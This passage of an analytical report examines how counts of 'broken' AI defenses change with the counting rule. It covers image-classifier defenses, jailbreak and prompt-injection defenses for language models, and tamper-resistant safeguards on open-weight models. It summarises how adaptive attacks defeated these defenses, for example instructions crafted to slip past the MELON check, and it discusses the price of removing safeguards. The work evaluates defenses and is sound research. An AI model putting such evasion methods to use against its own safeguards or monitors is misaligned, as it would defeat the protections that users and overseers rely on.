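For gpt-oss, the second period was close to zero in biology, because another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released model on most of the tests that Wallace and colleagues used. Even a perfect safeguard on gpt-oss would have kept little from an attacker willing to use one of those other models.

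Developers may also overestimate their lead. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, it estimated that another company would release a similar model in 6 to 18 months. By the end of that month, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders might have less time than expected. Neither company had made these abilities available to everyone, so the comparison shows how fast a competitor caught up but doesn't show when attackers gained access.

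Hossain and colleagues put the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at only several months. A safeguard that lasts three months on the most capable open-weight model could therefore cover much of the period in which that model has no equal.

### Following the price over time

Researchers could measure how long the added cost lasts by choosing one open-weight model, keeping its safeguard and the definition of a successful attack fixed, and recording the price of the cheapest known attack every month. The price should include data and labor as well as computing. They should also record the date when the first working copy with the safeguard defeated became public. To avoid spreading a dangerous model, they could test a safeguard that blocks a harmless skill.

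*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes FAR.AI's leaderboard, which estimates in dollars what an attack costs. But those estimates are for jailbreaks, and the developer of a closed model can raise the price again by fixing a weakness. Developers can't fix weights that have already been downloaded, so newly discovered attacks can only lower the price of attacking them.

If the price halves every h months, the time until an attacker with budget b can afford it is:

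months of protection = h × log₂(starting price ÷ b)

If a safeguard initially cost $25,000 to remove and the price halved every six months, someone with $100 would be unable to afford removing it for about four years. If the price halved every month, that would take about eight months. If someone published a copy of the model with the safeguard removed, anyone willing to use that copy could immediately avoid the cost.

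Such records for several safeguards would test both views. If prices usually fell below $100 or free copies appeared within weeks, the feasibility rule would be the better guide to releasing open weights. If prices stayed in the thousands for a year and no free copies appeared, the lone attacker's cost would be a reasonable measure.

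## How the counting rule changes the share of defenses called broken

The best-known tallies of broken defenses cover nine defenses in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and twelve in 2025. People use them as base rates when someone proposes a new defense. The same nine results from 2018 can give a rate from 44% to 89%, depending on the counting rule.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues studied the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose papers argued for robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. Among them, input transformations crop, compress or partly rebuild each image before classification, and stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's internal values. A third, local intrinsic dimensionality, is the detector whose developers said it was not a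 defense.

| Defense | Images | Limit on changes | Accuracy after the attack | Published claim false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Small photos | 8 levels per pixel | 0% | Yes |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Small photos | 8 levels per pixel | 0% | Yes |
| Input transformations | Large photos | Average over the image | 0% | Yes |
| Randomization | Large photos | 8 levels per pixel | 0% | Yes |
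| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Small photos | 8 levels per pixel | 5% | Yes |
| PixelDefend | Small photos | 8 levels per pixel | 9% | Yes |
| Cascade adversarial training | Small photos | 4 levels per pixel | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training | Small photos | 8 levels per pixel | 47% | No |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | Average over the image | 55% | Yes |

Different rules turn these results into different tallies:

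| Rule for "broken" | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to 0% | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Athalye and colleagues call the break complete | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| The published claim is false | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Accuracy falls below 20% | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Accuracy falls below 50% | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| The published claim is false, with three omitted papers added | 7 of 12 | 58% |

The claim rule and the 20% threshold both count 78% of defenses as broken, but not the same ones. Defense-GAN is broken only under the claim rule, because it fell short of its claim but kept 55% accuracy. The threshold instead counts cascade adversarial training, whose paper had already reported its low accuracy. Raising the threshold to 50% adds adversarial training, which researchers usually treat as the method to beat.

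The same seven defenses count as broken under the baseline rule and the 20% threshold. Four of them do no better than an undefended model, and the other three do worse than adversarial training.

Of the three omitted papers, two offered provable guarantees and one claimed only to resist attackers who cannot see inside the model. Athalye and colleagues did not attack them, so reporting 7 of 12 as broken counts three untested defenses as unbroken. If all three had failed, the count would have been 10 of 12. Estimating how often a defense paper at that conference was wrong requires all 12. The nine are the better comparison for a new defense that has no proof and claims to resist a fully informed attacker. A strict judge might also drop local intrinsic dimensionality, which its developers did not offer as a defense, leaving 6 of 8 broken.

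The accuracy figures come from tests of differing difficulty. Small photos are much harder to classify than digits, and large photos are much harder still. Cascade training was tested at half the usual limit on pixel changes, so its 15% would probably be lower at the usual limit. On large photos, the attackers also had to produce a specific wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. A 20% cutoff is therefore harder for some defenses to meet than for others.

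### Defense-GAN and thermometer encoding

The Defense-GAN paper proposes redrawing each image before classifying it, and tests this defense with an attack that can change images by any amount. The attack fooled the weakest version of the defense on 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. Athalye and colleagues took these low rates as a sign that the attack was faulty, since an attacker with no limit on changes should always succeed.

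They built two attacks. The first searched among the pictures the generator can draw and found an adversarial example for every image, each in under a minute. On average, the changes were about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. But those pictures would survive intact only if the redrawing step were perfect. The real step is imprecise, so they needed the second attack, which worked 45% of the time.

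Athalye and colleagues called the break partial for that reason. They recorded 55% accuracy and noted that the principle behind the defense has 0%. Counting by principle would therefore put five defenses at 0% instead of four. The 55% is the right figure for someone who installs Defense-GAN as published, but the 0% matters more to a researcher who hopes to improve it, because a more precise redrawing step would preserve more of the adversarial pictures.

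The table's 0% for thermometer encoding applies to the encoding alone. The version with adversarial training kept 30%. The claim is false either way, but under the 20% threshold the combined version is unbroken, so the number of broken defenses falls from seven to six.

PixelDefend with adversarial training does about as well as adversarial training alone, so scoring it in that form lowers the count to five. The share of defenses below 20% falls from 78% to 56% without any new attack. Scoring the combined version is a fairer test of what a developer would get, but scoring PixelDefend without adversarial training better shows whether the new idea contributes anything.

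### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, including ICLR. They described their goal as "not to reduce analyzed model's accuracy all the way to 0%" but to show that the original tests were too weak. By that standard they succeeded thirteen times out of thirteen. They often went much further:

| Defense | Method | Result of the new attack |
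|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 0% accuracy |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several models to differ from one another | 0% accuracy |
| The Odds Are Odd | Flags images that respond unusually to noise | Flags none of the attacks |
| Generative classifiers | Tests how well each label explains the image | Attack always works on small photos |
| Rethinking softmax cross entropy | Trains the model toward fixed target points | Under 0.5% accuracy |
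| EMPIR | Takes a vote among models of different numerical precision | 1.5% accuracy |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines models that answer different yes-or-no questions | Under 5% accuracy |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Compresses and restores the image | 14.8 altered pixels are enough, against 15 with no defense |
| Temporal dependency | Compares partial and full transcripts of speech | 46 units of noise are enough, against 41 with no defense |
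| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Flags images by their response to noise and further attack | Broken with an attack built for this defense |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the image with others | 43.9% accuracy, against 42.5% for the same model without it |
| ME-Net | Deletes and reconstructs pixels | 15% accuracy, or 32% with adversarial training |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a separate detector for each label | 11% or 37% accuracy, depending on the version |

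Ten of the thirteen defenses (77%), all but the last three, fell to almost zero accuracy or to about the level of an undefended model. A rule that required exactly 0% accuracy would exclude at least three more, including EMPIR, whose remaining 1.5% has no practical use. A judge who considered temporal dependency's 12% increase in required noise meaningful would count nine broken defenses instead of ten.

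Requiring a defense to beat the best simple alternative has the opposite effect, and all thirteen count as broken. Mixup Inference adds almost nothing to the adversarially trained model underneath it, and the other two exceptions are less robust than ordinary adversarial training. The claim rule also gives 100%, although it tests something different.

ME-Net's inventors had attacked it and reported about 35% accuracy, or 50% with adversarial training. Their attack did not account properly for the random choice of which pixels to delete. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 random choices at each step, which produced the lower figures. A second version of ME-Net, with a slower reconstruction method, kept 13% accuracy. They did not test that version with adversarial training because the training would have taken about ten years of processor time. The tally still counts all versions of ME-Net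 as one defense with one verdict.

Tramèr and colleagues had expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks. The defense trains a detector for each label to reject altered images that belong under other labels. Its inventors tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, although an attacker has to fool only one. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one label at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the version that adds the detectors to an ordinary classifier, and from 55% to 37% for the version that uses the detectors alone. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so these figures are probably close to final. If a defense counts as broken when accuracy falls below 20%, the first version is broken and the second, from the same paper, is not.

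### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues reported an attack success rate "above 90% for most" of their twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The individual results are:

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| StruQ | 100% |
| RPO | 98% |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Over 95% |
| MELON | 95%, or 76% if the attacker does not know about the defense |
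| Protect AI | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| PIGuard | 71% |

Ten of the twelve defenses have attack success rates above 90%, but three of those ten depend on how one reads the results. MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that take effect only in the real run. An attacker who doesn't know it succeeds 76% of the time, and using that figure lowers the count to nine. Protect AI and Model Armor are both at exactly 90% in the detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so counting only rates strictly above 90% removes them too and leaves seven.

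Data Sentinel could raise the total to eleven if its result counts as a complete break. Its 80% figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's job instead of the user's, such as sorting spam when the user had asked whether a text was positive or negative, rather than how often the attack succeeded. An undefended model does the attacker's job about as accurately, and Nasr and colleagues say they bypassed the defense in every case.

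All twelve are broken if each defense implied that it would stop most attacks. This is a loose use of the claim rule, since not every defense came with a precise claim. Prompt sandwiching, for example, comes from an online guide.

The choice of language model matters even more than these decisions about coding. Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defenses with four different models:

| | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
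|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with no added defense | 100% | 96% | 100% | 75% |
| Range with the seven defenses | 61–100% | 64–99% | 71–99% | 47–81% |
| Defenses with a rate above 90% | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Most of the seven defenses therefore count as broken on Llama, but none of them do on GPT-5 Mini. This is mostly because of GPT-5 Mini itself, which resisted a quarter of the attacks with no added defense.

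As in 2018, the tally leaves out the defenses most likely to survive. Some systems fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in the text cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen test cases. They name three such defenses, and counting them as unbroken would lower the share of broken defenses from 10 of 12 to 10 of 15. They also note that such defenses suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful.

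Earlier the same year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* that they had bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with success rates above 50%. They used 100 test cases and two agents built on small open-weight models. They tested all eight defenses on the agent based on Vicuna-7B but only six on the one based on Llama-3-8B, because the other two did not suit its design.

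Passing a 50% threshold is much more impressive on the Llama agent than on the Vicuna agent. With no defense, ordinary attacks worked only 9% of the time on the Llama agent but 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent. Zhan and colleagues compared their adaptive attacks with these ordinary attacks, but the baseline rule requires the success rate of the adaptive attacks themselves on the undefended agents.

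The evidence against the detectors is more direct. A detector trained to recognize injected instructions caught 61% of the ordinary attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

### Six tamper-resistant safeguards

For open-weight models, there is enough evidence to judge at least six safeguards under each rule:

| Safeguard | Claim rule | Baseline rule | Feasibility rule |
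|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, as first claimed | Broken | Not broken | Broken |
| RepNoise | Disputed | Broken | Broken |
| CRL | Not broken | Broken | Broken |
| SEAM | Not broken, on a narrow reading | Not broken, by a small margin | Broken |
| *Deep Ignorance* data filter | Not broken | Not broken | Depends on the cost of data |
| Viral protein filter | Not broken | Not broken | Broken |
| **Broken** | **1 or 2 of 6** | **2 of 6** | **5 or 6 of 6** |

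An advocate and a critic could agree on the result of every experiment, yet the advocate could say that most of these safeguards held up and the critic that nearly all of them failed. The graded rule has no column because it doesn't classify defenses as broken or unbroken. It would rank the *Deep Ignorance* filter near the top and RepNoise at the bottom.

The claim rule gave some of the highest counts for image defenses, but here it gives the lowest, mainly because several claims, such as CRL's, were narrow. TAR is the only clear failure, and only if the tally uses its original claim instead of the revised one.

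These six are not a representative sample. If Casper and colleagues are right that safeguards claimed to withstand thousands of steps usually withstand only hundreds, a fuller tally would include many more false claims.

### How qualifications disappear in citation

A tally changes again when other people summarize it. Athalye and colleagues (2018) wrote in their abstract that they had circumvented "6 completely, and 1 partially". In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) wrote that the 2018 team had "circumvented all seven", as background to explaining why slightly altered images can still fool commercial AI models. The wording is defensible, because Athalye and colleagues also wrote "circumventing seven of nine" in their conclusion. But a reader of the later paper would not know that one of the seven defenses still had 55% accuracy.

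Zhang and colleagues also wrote that all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study "could be broken using similar adaptive strategies". In that study, Tramèr and colleagues had stressed that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen. Three of the defenses also kept some accuracy that an undefended model would have lost. Florian Tramèr co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the 2020 study can't explain the difference.

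*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), which proposes new ways to detect prompt injections, reports the 2025 tally as success rates of over 90% "against twelve published defenses". It omits the original's "for most", which wrongly implies that attacks exceeded 90% against all twelve defenses. They did so against ten, and the rate for PIGuard was 71%. The same passage correctly reports the result from Zhan and colleagues as over 50% for all eight defenses. Two cases of lost detail do not show how common the problem is, but they are a good reason to take a base rate from the original paper.

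Munirathinam's tests show that a tally also depends on what counts as one defense. The project combines several detectors. An attack designed to evade the one that looks for sudden changes in writing style cut its detection rate from 100% to zero, but the full set still caught all 20 of the attacks. This is a complete break if each detector counts as a defense, but no break if only the full system does. The system's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack wasn't adapted to the whole set.

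### The share broken at each cost

None of these rates comes with a price. A more informative measure is the share of defenses that fall to an attacker who can spend up to a certain amount:

B(c) = (defenses broken at an attacker cost of c or less) ÷ (defenses tested)

B(c) never falls as c increases. A single base rate is one point on this curve, and people who quote one rarely state the value of c.

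The tests by Nasr and colleagues allow a rough version of the curve, with cost measured in queries to the defended model. For each defense, they reported how often the automated search succeeded and the median number of queries it needed when it did. By the time it has used that median number, the search has found at least half of its eventual successes. Suppose that a defense counts as broken once the search has succeeded in a fifth of all test cases. At least this many of the seven defenses had then fallen:

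| Queries per test case | On Gemini 2.5 Pro | On GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 22 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 46 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 76 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 110 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

These are minimums, since some defenses may have reached the one-fifth mark sooner. At 110 queries, the base rate is 100% for both models. At 22 queries, it is at least 71% for Gemini, but the data don't establish a minimum above zero for GPT-5 Mini.

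The curve also depends on the success rate the attacker needs. If a defense counts as broken only when the search succeeds in more than 90% of cases, the count for GPT-5 Mini is still zero after the full 800 queries. A complete description would therefore give the share of defenses broken for each combination of cost and required success rate.

In the AutoAdvExBench experiments on image defenses, the agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 of 51 research implementations, so B($0.51) is about 12%. Expert attackers, whose time costs far more, have disproved the claims of most of the defenses they chose to study. The two results are compatible because the attackers had very different budgets.

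Under the feasibility rule, a judge reads the share of broken defenses off the curve at whatever attacker cost seems ordinary. The claim rule is harder to place on the curve because it tests each defense against limits that its own authors chose. A safeguard that fails at 90 steps after a claim of 100 counts as broken, and so does one that fails at 9,000 after a claim of 10,000. The resulting rate measures how reliable authors' claims are and isn't tied to a particular attacker cost.

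Researchers could not yet plot B(c) for tamper-resistant safeguards with much confidence. They would need prices that include data and labor, and a way, such as a survival table, to handle tests that stopped before the safeguard broke.

### What small tallies can support

Even with an agreed rule, nine or thirteen defenses are a small number from which to predict the next one. Suppose that the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study were a random sample from a much larger population, and that attackers could disprove the claims of a share p of that population. The chance of thirteen false claims in a row would be p^13. This falls to 5% when:

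p = 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.79

With 95% confidence, then, the true share is at least 79%. The data do not establish that it is 100%.

For a count with some survivors, a standard choice is the Wilson interval:

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the observed share, n is the number of defenses, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten out of thirteen gives a range from about 50% to 92%.

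| Tally and rule | Count | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, accuracy of 0% | 4 of 9 | 19% to 73% |
| 2018, claim false | 7 of 9 | 45% to 94% |
| 2020, reduced to almost nothing or to an undefended model's level | 10 of 13 | 50% to 92% |
| 2020, claim false | 13 of 13 | At least 79% |
| 2025, success rate above 90% | 10 of 12 | 55% to 95% |

Both 2018 rules apply to the same nine defenses, so the gap between four and seven comes entirely from the definition of "broken". The ranges for the two rules overlap a great deal, but this doesn't mean the difference is due to chance.

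All of these ranges assume random sampling, which none of the tallies used. The 2018 study comes closest to avoiding this problem because it covered every paper of its kind at one conference. Its result of 7 of 9 therefore has no sampling error for that conference, but the rate is uncertain when applied to other years or other kinds of defense.

Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defenses by hand. Each had to come from a major conference and illustrate some idea clearly, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported every defense they initially selected, so they did not hide any failed attacks. But their reasons for choosing a defense could have raised or lowered the share they broke. For example, they picked k-Winners-Take-All because it deliberately relied on an effect that earlier work had called a fundamental flaw, and asymmetrical adversarial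 training because it looked unusually sound.

The bias can be large. Imagine 100 defenses, of which 60 have false claims. Attackers who are good at spotting weak designs could choose 13 of those 60 and break every one. The formula would then put the true share at 79% or more, even though it is 60%. Testing more defenses chosen in the same way would narrow the range without making it more accurate.

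Combining the tallies does not solve this. Across the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, 32 of 34 defenses (94%) count as broken under the claim rule, and 26 (76%) do if only complete or nearly complete breaks count, with the 90% threshold for language models. These defenses protect against different attacks, and many are not fully independent because they share ideas and weaknesses. The choice of targets and the attackers' skill are not independent either, since Nicholas Carlini took part in all three studies and Florian Tramèr in two. Adding the eight defenses from Zhan and colleagues would count prompt sandwiching twice.

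### Choosing a rate for a new safeguard

Suppose a developer says its new safeguard for an open-weight model withstands 2,000 fine-tuning steps. Someone deciding whether to believe that number needs the claim rate, preferably for safeguards that only their authors had tested.

A developer choosing between this safeguard and an older one should look at how often new safeguards beat the best existing method in independent tests. The tally's baseline has to be the developer's real alternative. In the 2020 study, changing the baseline from an undefended model to adversarial training raised the number of defenses counted as broken from ten to thirteen.

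Anyone deciding whether to publish the weights should use B(c), with c set to the budget of the attackers they are worried about. If any of those attackers would probably share an altered copy, c should be the budget of the richest one likely to do so. A regulator who wants to know how long a safeguard will delay attackers should use the range of costs at which similar safeguards have failed, rather than a rate.

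The choice still matters after somebody has tested the new safeguard. Suppose that second-party testers find nine out of ten flaws of the relevant kind, and that they find none in this case. If P is the base rate, the chance that a flaw remains is:

0.1 × P ÷ (0.1 × P + 1 − P)

After a clean test, the combined claim rate of 94% still gives about a 60% chance that the claim is false. The 76% rate for complete or nearly complete breaks gives only about a 25% chance that such a break is possible. A developer could reasonably conclude that the published number is probably wrong and that the safeguard will probably keep some of its value.

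Both rates come mostly from image classifiers and chatbots, so they may not apply to a safeguard against fine-tuning. The six tamper-resistance cases are more similar, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to give a reliable P. Until there are more cases, the price of the cheapest known attack on the most similar safeguard is probably a better guide than any base rate.
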